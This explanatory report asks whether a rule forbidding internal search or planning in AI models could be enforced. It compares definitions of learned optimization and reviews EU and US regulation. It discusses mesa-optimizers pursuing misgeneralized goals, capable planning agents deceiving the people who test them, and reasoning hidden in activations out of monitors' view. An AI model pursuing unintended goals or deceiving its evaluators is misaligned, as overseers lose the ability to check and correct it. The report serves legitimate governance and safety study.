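# Can "no internal search or planning" be an enforceable requirement for AI models?

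## What the requirement would forbid and what enforcement demands

Modern AI models are neural networks that developers train rather than program. Some AI safety researchers worry that training can produce a network that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, possibly one its developers never wanted. One conceivable response is to forbid such networks. A hospital group buying a model to schedule its operating theatres, or a regulator deciding whether to license one, might set the developer this requirement: "The model performs no internal search or planning." Search here means generating or comparing candidate outputs, actions or plans and selecting among them by some score. Planning is search over sequences of future actions or outputs, using predictions of where they lead. This report calls a legal or contractual rule with this content an absence requirement.

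A developer subject to this requirement cannot look up the algorithm its model runs, because nobody at the company wrote it.

### How a network comes to run an algorithm nobody wrote

A neural network performs a long series of arithmetic operations. An input, such as a piece of text, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with stored numbers, called weights, and passes the results to the next layer. These intermediate results are called activations. They change with the input, while the weights normally stay fixed after training. A large language model has billions of weights or more.

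At the start, the weights are random and the output is useless. The training program runs the network on an example, scores how far the output is from the desired one, and calculates which small change to each weight would have improved the score. It makes those changes and moves on to the next example. This process is called gradient descent. People choose the architecture, the data and the scoring method, but they do not set the individual weights, a point that *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) stresses at the outset. Whatever procedure the weights end up encoding is there because it scored well.

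An inspector of ordinary software can read the source code and look for a search routine. An inspector of a neural network can read the exact value of every weight, but the weights are unlabelled numbers, and recording the activations only yields more of them. Interpretability research tries to work out from weights and activations what computation the network performs. Much of the case for or against requiring the absence of internal search or planning depends on how good these methods are.

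### Learned optimization and the case for excluding it

A network trained to print a path through a maze might memorize a list of turns. It might instead learn a general path-finder, which tries out routes internally and prints one that reaches the exit. For a long maze, the list takes more space to describe than the path-finder. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a companion post to the paper by Hubinger and colleagues, argues that a training process biased toward compact solutions could therefore produce the path-finder even if it only ever used one maze.

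The requirement would forbid learned optimization, in which a network internally searches or plans toward an objective because training produced this behavior, without anyone having programmed it. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and call a trained model that is itself an optimizer a mesa-optimizer.

Another maze illustrates their worry. An agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn identical rewards, so training cannot distinguish the two goals. Now put the agent in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. It may head for the doors, or it may navigate every maze flawlessly to the red objects. An agent that had broken down would bump into walls, and someone would notice. This one still navigates skillfully but pursues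 the wrong goal, and a capable model that did the same in the real world could do far more damage than one that had broken down.

Identifying and correcting the objective a trained network has learned is an unsolved problem. Hubinger and colleagues remark that developers might not need to solve it if they could prevent mesa-optimizers from arising. A ban on internal search or planning would require developers to prevent them.

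The argument's originators fear a network that pushes toward a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search comes with such objectives, but concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them. If the assumption is wrong, a ban on search would forbid harmless pathfinding networks and miss a network that reaches a bad outcome through learned habits.

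The other difficulty is that search is useful, so a ban has a price. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* gives a toy model of why training might favour it. Suppose training can supply P bits of optimization in total, and the network will face N kinds of situation, each needing its own policy. Building in a search procedure that contributes x bits to each situation uses up f(x) of the budget. The rest goes into tuning habits, and the base optimizer has to spread that tuning over all N kinds. Each situation then gets

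(P − f(x)) / N + x.

When an AI model faces few kinds of situation, its performance depends mostly on tuned habits. As the number of kinds, N, grows, the first term shrinks toward zero and performance depends almost entirely on x, the search that happens at run time. The post calls its simplifications questionable. Still, if the formula is even roughly right, forbidding search would slightly reduce the performance of a narrow classifier and greatly reduce that of a general-purpose model, which is the sort of model people most want to constrain.

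### Three places where search can happen

The word "internal" in the hospital's clause needs a definition. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the network makes one pass, running once from its first layer to its last, and scores every token in its vocabulary. Surrounding software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

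Suppose the model has to fit eleven operations into three theatres. It might compare several timetables within its activations during a pass and output only the best one, so a reader of the output would not know that it had compared any. It might instead write the comparison out, noting that theatre two runs late if the hip replacement goes first, then trying the hernia first, and so on until it settles on a timetable. The intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before its answer is called its chain of thought. Or the model might compare nothing and only score timetables one at a time for an ordinary scheduling program, which generates ten thousand of them and keeps the best. The hospital could receive the same timetable in all three cases.

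Search by software outside the model is easy to inspect, since engineers wrote it and anyone with the code can read it. According to *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the strongest Go, chess and shogi programs of 2019 worked this way: a hand-written tree search explored the moves and a trained network evaluated them. The post also suggests, without experimental evidence, that supplying search from outside might reduce the benefit of learning it internally. A clause against all planning would outlaw this readable search, and might make models more likely to learn internal search that people can't read.

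Chain of thought is harder to classify. The search is in one sense learned, since the habit of weighing options in writing came from training and not from a programmer, but it is also visible. A clause that covered chain of thought would rule out the reasoning models that the leading developers sell, because those models rely heavily on writing out options and comparing them. Exempting it would let a developer sell a model that plans at any length, provided it plans in text.

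The text is also an incomplete record, because a model can do multi-step reasoning in its activations without writing it down. Researchers call this latent reasoning. A model's opaque serial depth, which is how long a chain of computation can run between human-readable steps, depends on its architecture. Later passes can also reuse activations stored from earlier ones, so a comparison could stretch over several tokens without appearing in any of them. A clause about "a single pass" would not cover such a comparison.

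The interpretation of the requirement closest to the original worry covers search in the model's activations, whether in one forward pass or across several. It leaves search that the model writes out, and search that happens outside the model, to separate clauses. It is also the hardest interpretation to check.

### What an enforceable rule needs

To be enforceable, a requirement that AI models do no internal search or planning needs counterparts to the features that make a limit on car exhaust enforceable. The exhaust rule sets a figure in grams per kilometre, so a manufacturer knows the target before designing the engine. Any competent laboratory can run the same test cycle. The manufacturer must submit a car and pass the test before selling the model, and a failure brings a recall or a fine.

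The requirement needs a definition that tells developers in advance what it forbids. Training a large model is expensive, and a developer who learns only afterwards that the result is illegal has had no fair chance to comply. But *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, by the researchers who coined the term, says there is "no general and precise definition" of an optimizer. The working definition of search given above would cover every language model if a court read it literally, because every language model scores all the tokens in its vocabulary so that software can pick a high-scoring one, which is comparing candidate outputs by a score. Nobody means to ban that, so the drafter has to find wording that excludes it but still covers the path-finder.

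Enforcement needs a test that different inspectors would apply in the same way. One common interpretability tool is a probe, a small model that an investigator trains to read a chosen piece of information from a network's activations. Suppose one inspector trains a probe for planning on mazes, another trains one on chess, and they reach opposite verdicts about the same network. Without an agreed procedure, the outcome for the developer depends on which inspector examined the network.

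Enforcement also requires access to the model's internals. A hospital that uses the model over the internet sees only text. Someone acting for the hospital would need the weights, the means to record activations and probably the training records, all of which developers guard closely. Watching the model's behaviour may be a poor substitute. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that tests are unlikely to uncover dangerous tendencies in sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, because such agents have an incentive to deceive the people testing them.

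Enforcement also requires deciding who bears the burden of proof, and so who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. This matters more here than for exhaust limits, because inconclusive evidence may be the normal result. A network that nobody understands would pass if the regulator had to prove that search is present, but fail if the developer had to prove that it is absent. The second rule might amount to a ban on large networks in general. An inspector who resolves doubts in the developer's favour also risks false clearance, which means certifying a model that does contain learned optimization. This could cause harm if the hospital relied on the certificate and supervised the model less.

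Finally, a breach needs a remedy. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes remedies that American legislators have proposed for other AI rules. The SAFE AI Act would combine civil penalties with emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. A contract could add refunds and termination. Repair is harder than in ordinary code, where an engineer can delete a search routine. A model may have no such routine to delete, so the developer may have to retrain it, with no assurance that the next version will comply.

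### Rules on mechanism, behaviour, design and inputs

An absence requirement regulates mechanism, so compliance depends on what computation the network performs. Such rules are rare even as proposals. The closest proposal is Boddy and Joseph's *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025), which calls for legal limits on a model's "agency". They would train probes to measure three quantities from the model's activations: how rigidly it holds to its preferences, how far it proceeds without human input, and how persistently it pursues a goal past obstacles. Each quantity gets a target between −1 and 1, and a controller shifts the activations until the probe's reading matches. A regulator could then set a maximum, as with exhaust emissions, and prohibit further development or deployment beyond it. But the limit would be only as reliable as the probes, and Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that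 their approach still needs empirical validation. The probes also don't measure search, so a model could score low on persistence and still compare a hundred plans before each answer.

Rules on behaviour apply to what a system does, regardless of how it works internally. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues for such a rule. Inspectors can observe how long an agent runs without human approval far more easily than they can identify its algorithm, but they can detect the behaviour only if it occurs while someone is observing the system.

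Design rules restrict how developers build a model, for example by limiting its depth or memory. Extreme restrictions can rule out internal search entirely. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* notes that a model that learns a separate answer for every possible input, like a lookup table, can never be a mesa-optimizer. However, such a model is useless for most of what people want from AI.

Rules on inputs restrict what goes into training, such as data or computing power. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) suggested that compute limits could slow the arrival of more agentic systems. It also floated a threshold of agency above which a system could not enter sectors such as energy, finance or health care. Computing power is easy to count, but *AI Agents Should be Regulated* objects that training compute can mislead when an agent reasons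 and plans at run time.

A proxy rule is a rule on design or inputs that legislators adopt because the mechanism is too hard to check. It provides a clearer test but fits less closely with what people worry about.

### The law as of December 2026

No known law requires AI models to have no internal search or planning. The frontier AI laws enacted by California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These are mostly duties on the company. The European Union's AI Act predates the widespread use of AI agents, and *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds it poorly suited even to governing what agents visibly do.

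Bills in the US Congress go further in other ways. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main ones, none of which has passed. All three would set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and would let a federal body require limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. None of the provisions the paper describes depends on which algorithm a network runs. A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban artificial superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

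The closest published proposal is from Cohen and colleagues, who would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. The ban explicitly targets planning, but they expect testing to fail, so they would also regulate inputs by strictly controlling the resources needed to build such agents.

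## Competing definitions of learned optimization

A ban on learned optimization has to define "optimizer", and researchers have proposed several incompatible definitions. Some depend on the algorithm a system runs, and others on what the system does or would do if its circumstances changed.

To compare these definitions, suppose a four-by-four grid has an exit in one corner. Walls between some of the squares leave exactly one route to the exit from each of the other fifteen. A piece starts six moves from the exit, and at each step a program moves it up, down, left or right. Suppose also that training has produced three such programs, each in a separate network, and that somebody has decoded them.

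- The lookup table stores fifteen moves, one for each square, and plays the one stored for the piece's current square.
- The breadth-first search receives a map of the walls and the exit. It lists every square one move away from the piece, then every square two moves away, and so on until the exit turns up. Then it traces the route back and plays the first move.
- The distance rule contains a learned estimate of how far each square is from the exit. It receives the four squares that the four moves would lead to, and plays the move with the lowest estimate.

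On every square, all three programs choose the same move.

### Search for an explicit objective

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The elements can be outputs, policies, plans, strategies or something similar. This defines an optimizer by its internal mechanism, whatever its inputs and outputs look like.

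Their example is a bottle cap, taken from Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*. A cap keeps water in a bottle but runs no algorithm. The optimizer was the person who searched through possible designs for one that worked. Filan used the cap as a counterexample to definitions on which a system optimizes for whatever would happen less if someone removed or scrambled the system. Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* gives the opposite kind of counterexample, optimizers that fail this criterion. On the grid, suppose a backup program would bring the piece to the exit whenever the breadth-first search failed. Deleting the search would then not change where the piece ends up, even though the search had been running all along.

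Under the definition by Hubinger and colleagues, the breadth-first search is plainly an optimizer and the lookup table is plainly not, although the search qualifies only if "explicitly represented" is read loosely. The search program checks whether each square is the exit, so an inspector could find the goal of reaching the exit in it. But no part of the program represents a preference for short routes. It finds the shortest route only because it examines near squares before far ones.

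The distance rule is much harder to classify. It compares four candidates by their estimated distance, which fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer's objective as whatever criterion it uses to select among possible outputs. But one of their examples suggests that the rule is not a mesa-optimizer. A DQN is a network that learns to estimate the value of each available action, so that the system can take the best one. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a plain DQN that played chess well would plausibly have learned something like a tree search internally, which would make it a mesa-optimizer. They would have had little reason to bring up an internal search if they thought that picking the highest of a few learned values was already enough.

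The word "internally" is also a problem. Suppose the network only supplies the distance estimates, and a few lines of ordinary code outside it compare them and pick the lowest. The calculation is the same as when the network does the comparison itself, so a developer could change the program's legal status just by moving those lines into or out of the network.

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to tell whether a given model is a mesa-optimizer, because there is no general and precise definition and interpretability is limited. Later usage has not supplied such a definition. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes a mesa-optimizer as a model that searches for a good answer, for instance by planning, rather than memorizing one for each situation. That contrast separates the breadth-first search from the lookup table but does not classify the distance rule.

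### Selection and control

Demski's *Selection vs Control*, a response to the work on mesa-optimizers, argues that "optimizer" covers two different processes. A selection process tries out candidates, gets feedback on each one and outputs the best. Only the final output matters, so bad candidates along the way only waste time. A control process gets one attempt, so every adjustment counts. A heat-seeking missile, for example, uses what its sensors report to steer along a single path, because it can't fly a thousand paths and keep the best.

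The definition by Hubinger and colleagues covers only selection, which is identified by a system's internal mechanism. Control is judged by results, so a system that steers well counts as a controller whatever happens inside it. To judge a controller, an inspector has to decide what it is steering toward and how badly an unguided system would have done. Demski considers both judgements quite subjective.

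On the grid, all three programs control the piece equally well. The breadth-first search is also a selection process inside a controller, which is how Demski describes chess programs. The lookup table selects nothing. The distance rule resembles what Demski calls the most basic example of selection, a filter that accepts some candidates and rejects others in a single round. Such a filter can do only limited optimization, so the distance rule only barely counts as selection.

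The distinction matters for a ban because Demski thinks a system could powerfully pursue a target without any search, and a ban on search would still permit that system. Plants do something like this, and so might a missile that steers by a formula. Demski thinks such a system could be severely misaligned, though it would not carry out an explicitly planned betrayal. Demski does not formally state the distinction and doubts that anyone understands mesa-optimizers well enough to be confident about such claims.

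### Where the system ends up

Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimization by the behavior of a whole physical system, without a separate optimizer. An optimizing system tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations, its basin of attraction, toward a much smaller set of target configurations, even when disturbed along the way. A ball in a valley qualifies because it rolls back to the bottom after a push, and a growing tree also qualifies. A bottle cap does not qualify because nothing brings back a water molecule that gets out of the bottle.

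This definition is based on behaviour, including how the system responds to disturbance. An inspector would have to decide where the system begins and ends, identify the target set, and disturb the system to test those responses.

The grid, the piece and the program together form an optimizing system, because the piece reaches the exit from any of fifteen squares, even if someone moves it off its route. This is true for all three programs, including the lookup table.

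Flint also describes features that come in degrees, and these do distinguish the programs. One is robustness. If one passage closes and another opens, only the breadth-first search, given an updated map, is sure to find the new route. Another is retargetability, the ability to give the system a new target with a tiny change. Marking a different square as the exit on the map redirects the breadth-first search, whereas the lookup table needs several new entries and the distance rule needs a new set of estimates.

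Flint's definition suits a rule about models poorly because it applies to a model and its surroundings together. Flint classifies a feed-forward network that identifies faces in images as an AI system but not an optimizing system. The lookup table would also do nothing of interest in isolation, but it becomes part of an optimizing system because the grid keeps returning the piece's new position to it. Under a rule based on this definition, a developer could sell the same network to two customers and be in breach with only one of them, because the customers use it in different surroundings.

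Critics also say such definitions are too broad. According to *Defining optimization*, a page from a wiki on the theory of agents, most attempted definitions would include any dynamical system that settles into an attractor, even when the result is boring.

### How well a goal predicts the behaviour

Two other definitions come from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that it makes sense to attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behavior.

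Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this idea into a probability. A device hypothesis describes a system directly as a mapping from inputs to outputs. An agent hypothesis describes it as pursuing some goal more or less competently. If M_d is the average probability that the device hypotheses gave to the observed moves, and M_g is the corresponding average for the agent hypotheses, then with equal prior odds

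P(agent | moves) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

Suppose an inspector has watched the piece make its six moves to the exit. The only agent hypothesis is that the program heads for the exit but makes errors at some unknown rate. If every error rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely in advance, the chance of six correct moves is 1/7. The device hypothesis is that the program is a table with one unknown move for each square. Under this hypothesis, each move has a probability of 1/4, so all six together have a probability of 1/4,096. The formula then gives a probability of about 99.8 percent that the program is an agent.

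The formula gives this result for all three programs, so even the lookup table has a probability close to 1 of being an agent rather than a device. The calculation is correct. Orseau and colleagues present the figure as a subjective probability, relative to the observer's knowledge and prior assumptions, and "it heads for the exit" is a shorter account of the moves than a list of them. In their grid experiments, a system that ran in circles for 25 steps was classified as a device, but one that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away was still classified as an agent.

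MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the probability with a score. For a policy π and a utility function U, which assigns a value to each outcome, the score is

MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ ( log π′(D | what the policy observes) − log(1/n) ) ].

MEG (maximum entropy goal-directedness) measures how much better an observer predicts a policy's decisions by assuming the goal than by guessing at random. The sum runs over the policy's decisions D, each with n options, and E_π is the average over what the policy does. The comparison policy π′ is as random as it can be while achieving a given level of utility, and the maximum is over those levels. A mouse that moves toward the cheese 80 percent of the time and away from it otherwise scores 0.19. A mouse that always moves toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

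If utility is 1 for standing at the exit after six moves and 0 otherwise, only one sequence of moves succeeds. Each of the three programs then gets the maximum possible score, 6 × log 4, or about 8.3.

The inspector needs the policy or recordings of its behavior, and must be able to run other policies in the same environment and choose which variables the goal might concern. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score depends heavily on this choice of variables. If the variables include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy can get a maximal score, since it perfectly achieves the goal of doing what it does. If they omit what the system aims at, the score may be misleadingly low, so a low score does not establish that a system lacks goals. In their experiments, the score for a known goal also fell as the goal became easier to reach, so a legal maximum score would have to specify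 the task.

### What would happen if the world were different

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it is not an agent under this definition because it would not change size if the pipe were wider.

Their simplest case is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. An experimenter lowers this probability of cheese on the right to 0.1, lets the mouse learn of the change, and checks whether it now goes left. The experimenter then cuts the connection between the mouse's position and whether it gets cheese, to find out what the mouse is after. If the mouse stops responding to how slippery the ice is, its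 position was only a means to the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues define agents by their behaviour, including behaviour under changes that may never occur in use. To apply the definition, an inspector has to be able to change the environment, make the system aware of the change and run it again. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies agents correctly under five assumptions. One is that agents respond optimally to every change, which real networks will often fail to do.

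On the grid, the breadth-first search passes because it goes to the new exit when the exit is moved on its map. The lookup table fails. The distance rule still sends the piece to the old exit, but it adapts when the effects of "left" and "right" are swapped, because it evaluates the square each move leads to. It would adapt even if position had nothing to do with reaching the exit. By the logic of the mouse experiment, the distance rule is an agent whose goal is to stand on squares with low estimates.

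Retraining the lookup table after moving the exit would produce a table that leads to the new exit, so the table together with its training does adapt. Kenton and colleagues accept this consequence, writing that a trained policy with frozen weights is in general not an agent, whereas the training process is, and that the relevant notion of agency often includes how a system came about. Biehl and Virgo's *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) leaves out the creation process and relies on whether an observer can interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs in a decision problem. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the causal definition but also requires that the system be able to represent how actions relate to outcomes, which makes the definition depend on internal mechanism again.

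| Definition | Depends on | Lookup table | Breadth-first search | Distance rule | What an inspector needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | Mechanism | No | Yes | Unclear | The decoded algorithm |
| Demski, selection | Mechanism | No | Yes | Barely | The decoded algorithm |
| Demski, control | Behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Results in use, an assumed target and a baseline |
| Flint | Behaviour after disturbance | Yes | Yes | Yes | A system boundary, a target set and the power to disturb |
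| Orseau and colleagues | Behaviour | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% | Recorded moves, the environment and lists of hypotheses |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Behaviour | 8.3 (maximum) | 8.3 (maximum) | 8.3 (maximum) | The policy, the environment and a choice of variables |
| Kenton and colleagues | Behaviour under changed conditions | No, unless training counts | Yes | Yes, with an odd goal | The power to change the environment, inform the system and rerun it |

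### The argument from identical behaviour

The lookup table and the breadth-first search give the same output for every position on the grid, so an inspector cannot tell from outputs which program is running. If the law defines optimization by mechanism, outputs alone cannot show whether a developer has complied. Outputs may be enough if the law defines it by ordinary behaviour, but the law would then also prohibit the lookup table, which is just a list of fifteen moves.

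Success on unfamiliar problems is evidence of search only to the extent that nothing else could plausibly produce it. If the inspector tries a different grid, the original lookup table will fail and the breadth-first search will not, but a larger table could cover the new grid too. A four-by-four grid has 24 internal borders, each open or walled, which gives about 16.8 million layouts. With sixteen possible exits and fifteen starting squares for each, a table covering every layout would need up to four billion entries. An inspector who knows that a network is too small to hold such a table can reasonably rule the table out. This does not establish search, because the network may contain a compact distance rule that takes the layout into account.

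Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further and deny that there is an objective fact to find. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, from behaviour or from internals. They think inspecting internals fails because different systems can implement the same goal in radically different ways. To demonstrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. The test was narrow, since it used only tiny networks and raw weights, and a method that fails on weights might succeed on activations. But the same problem applies to search, because training could encode a breadth-first search in weights in many different ways, and an inspector who has learned to recognize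 one may miss the others.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) reaches a similar position by listing four choices an observer has to make before calling anything an agent: where the system's boundary lies, which causal variables to use, what counts as pursuing a goal, and which changes count as adaptation. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. Filan, too, regards agency as a mechanical fact about how a system works.

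A statute can stipulate the boundary and the variables before this dispute is settled, much as a tax code stipulates what counts as income. Whether a program lists squares and checks them for the exit is then a factual question about the program, though an inspector still has to answer it by examining the weights.

### Cases on the border

Even when the algorithm is known, a definition by mechanism leaves some cases open, such as how many candidates a system must compare to count as searching. The distance rule compares four moves. Looking two moves ahead would require comparing 16 sequences, and looking six moves ahead would require comparing 4,096, enough to find the exit from the starting square by brute force. The one-step rule becomes a thorough search somewhere between 4 and 4,096 candidates, but no number in that range is a natural legal limit.

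The number of candidates is a poor measure because a language model scoring its vocabulary compares far more candidates than the breadth-first search, which never has more than sixteen squares to examine. The breadth-first search differs because it looks ahead, working out what becomes reachable from each square it has reached. A limit on how many steps ahead a model looks would therefore address the original worry more directly than a limit on how many options it scores. The distance rule searches in the broad sense, because it compares candidates by a score, but it does not plan, because it never considers a sequence of moves.

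It is also unclear whether a learned estimate is an objective. The distance rule uses its estimate to choose, and on the test by Kenton and colleagues the estimate even determines the rule's goal. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) sets a higher standard, under which goals control behaviour and also combine with one another and with new knowledge. For example, someone who wants to run the Boston marathon and avoid injury can pursue both goals at once. The paper notes that mixing the behaviours suited to each goal does not in general produce behaviour suited to both.

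Suppose one square of the grid is wet and the piece should avoid it where possible. An engineer can mark that square on the breadth-first search's map, and the program will plan around it. The distance rule has nowhere to put this information, because its estimates are conclusions about which squares are good, learned in training for one exit and one set of walls. By this higher standard, the estimate is not a goal. The standard seems better for a ban because Hubinger and colleagues warn of systems that skilfully pursue the wrong target in unfamiliar conditions, and a system that can combine its target with new knowledge is much better equipped to do that. The line is still not sharp, since a rich enough estimate, trained on enough grids, could also take wet squares into account.

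The hardest case is a policy that has learned from the results of search. Suppose a developer runs the breadth-first search on millions of grids and trains a new network to copy its moves. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* distinguishes direct optimizers, which compute the best response while they run, from amortized optimizers, which evaluate a function they learned earlier. It says the two are better understood as ends of a spectrum, with sophisticated real systems, including humans, somewhere in between.

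Under a definition by mechanism, a pure copy does not search. The search took place during training, just as the search behind the bottle cap's design took place in the designer's head. Definitions by behaviour do not distinguish the copy from the original. Orseau and colleagues give the real example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its policy network played at a high level even without tree search, and "it wants to win" describes the network far more simply than a list of its weights does.

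A developer could therefore satisfy a ban on search by doing all the searching before delivery. This could count as compliance, because a copy that meets an unfamiliar grid will tend to run into walls, which is a more visible and less dangerous failure than heading efficiently for the wrong exit. But if the copy does well on unfamiliar grids, the inspector cannot tell from its moves whether it has only absorbed the results of search or has learned to search for itself.

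### How far vague words can help

A lawyer might find this worry about borders excessive. Courts apply terms such as "reasonable care" and "dangerous driving" without a general, precise definition. The clear cases guide most people, and judges settle the doubtful ones as they come up. The grid has clear cases too. A statute could give breadth-first search and a lookup table as examples of what it forbids and what it allows, and leave the distance rule to the courts.

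The law can also regulate by degree. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven influential definitions of AI agents, only three of which mention planning. They grade systems on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality instead of choosing one definition, and they adapt their autonomy scale from the levels engineers use for self-driving vehicles. A regulator could similarly grade how far ahead a model looks, with stricter duties at each higher level.

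This reply defeats the objection that a law cannot use a word without a precise boundary, but drafters would still have to choose the word carefully. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) points out that in computer science an "agent" is a tool that extends someone's capacity, while in law an agent extends the legal personality of the person it acts for. "Search" and "planning" have less established legal meaning.

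The reply helps much less when the facts are hidden. In a trial for dangerous driving, the court can usually establish how the car moved, and the argument is about whether that counts as dangerous. In a dispute over a trained network, both sides might agree on how to label all three programs and still not know which of them the network contains. Precedents would not fix this, because a ruling that one system counts as an optimizer helps the next developer only if that developer can tell whether its own system works the same way.

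Vague terms also work because people can avoid borderline cases. A driver who is unsure what counts as dangerous can slow down. But a developer doesn't directly choose the algorithm that training by gradient descent produces, and can be similarly cautious only by restricting the architecture, the training or the task so severely that search could not arise.

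## Drafting the requirement as law or contract

### The European Commission's line between search and AI

In 2025 the European Commission tried to sort computer programs into two legal categories, partly by the methods they use, which is close to what the drafter of a ban on internal search would have to do. Most of the EU's AI Act applies only to an "AI system", and a program counts as one only if, among other things, it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain what this condition means. The classification can be expensive for a company, because the maximum fine for breaching the Act's prohibitions is 7% of annual worldwide turnover, according to the law blog Data Protection Report.

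Paragraphs 39 and 48 of the Commission's text seem to conflict on whether using search makes a program an AI system. In paragraph 39 the Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that do, but in paragraph 48 it places "classical heuristics" outside the definition and gives as an example a chess program that uses minimax, a very old search method. Such a program tries each of its possible moves, then each reply, then each answer to the reply, down to some depth, and plays the move that leaves it best off if the opponent also plays well.

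In paragraph 42, which comes closer to learned search, the Commission excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation or speed up established methods, including machine-learning models that supply "learned approximations, heuristics, or search strategies". One example is a satellite system that uses a trained model to predict network traffic and allocate power and bandwidth. A network that has learned to search can therefore fall outside Europe's AI law, even though the law covers an early medical expert system that learned nothing from data.

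One of the Commission's reasons is that, under Recital 12 in the Act's preamble, the definition should not cover systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons", and a minimax program applies rules that programmers wrote. But people also wrote the rules in the expert systems of paragraph 39. The Commission also reasons that optimisation systems do not go beyond "basic data processing", and it treats many years of established use as a sign of this. Its best reason, in paragraph 45, is that when these systems adjust themselves, they improve computational performance without changing the model by which they decide. For example, a network that approximates cloud physics in a weather forecast only makes an established calculation faster. This distinction is sensible, but it concerns the job a component does, so it is little use to a drafter who wants to forbid a method.

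Critics attacked the reasoning when the Commission published an earlier version in February 2025. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, objects that how long people have used a technique is irrelevant. It adds that under recital 12 a system goes beyond basic data processing if it enables any one of learning, reasoning or modelling. The group also worries about logistic regression, a statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The Commission mentions it among the excluded methods, yet an authority could use it to decide who receives public benefits. The Commission kept the disputed sentences in its July text. Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance On "AI systems"*, by a partner at the law firm Linklaters, calls the exclusion of optimisation odd because many AI tools just solve optimisation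 problems.

The Linklaters article also suggests that the confusion may matter little in practice, because the Act's heavy duties apply to a few kinds of use and to general-purpose models, where the technology will usually be AI under any definition. The European Commission likewise expects most AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. It describes its guidelines as non-binding and warns against applying the definition mechanically.

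That much looseness is tolerable when a definition is only used to decide whether further questions apply. Under a ban on internal search there would be no further questions, so classifying a program as searching would make it illegal. The Commission classified search inconsistently even though it had an easier task, because anyone can look up how minimax works and the Commission never had to find out whether a trained network contained it.

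### Planning as a risk to assess

In the same guidelines, the European Commission treats it as ordinary that an AI system may have goals nobody programmed. It writes that a system's objectives can be implicit, that they may arise from training data, and that people may deduce them from the system's behaviour.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI takes a similar approach to planning. The Code is voluntary, and developers can follow it to meet their duties under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models. The chapter's appendices list "capabilities of long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising" among fourteen model capabilities, which range from offensive hacking to everyday features such as using tools and processing images. A separate list of propensities includes "'goal-pursuing', harmful resistance to goal modification,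 or 'power-seeking'".

Both lists contain potential sources of systemic risk, and a developer that signs the Code agrees to consider them. For instance, it must consider whether its model's planning ability contributes to loss of control, which the drafters describe as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The developer then judges whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria from its own safety framework, and adds safeguards if it is not. A developer can comply even if its model plans a year ahead. It also doesn't need to know how the model plans, because the Code treats planning as a capability, which evaluators can measure by setting tasks.

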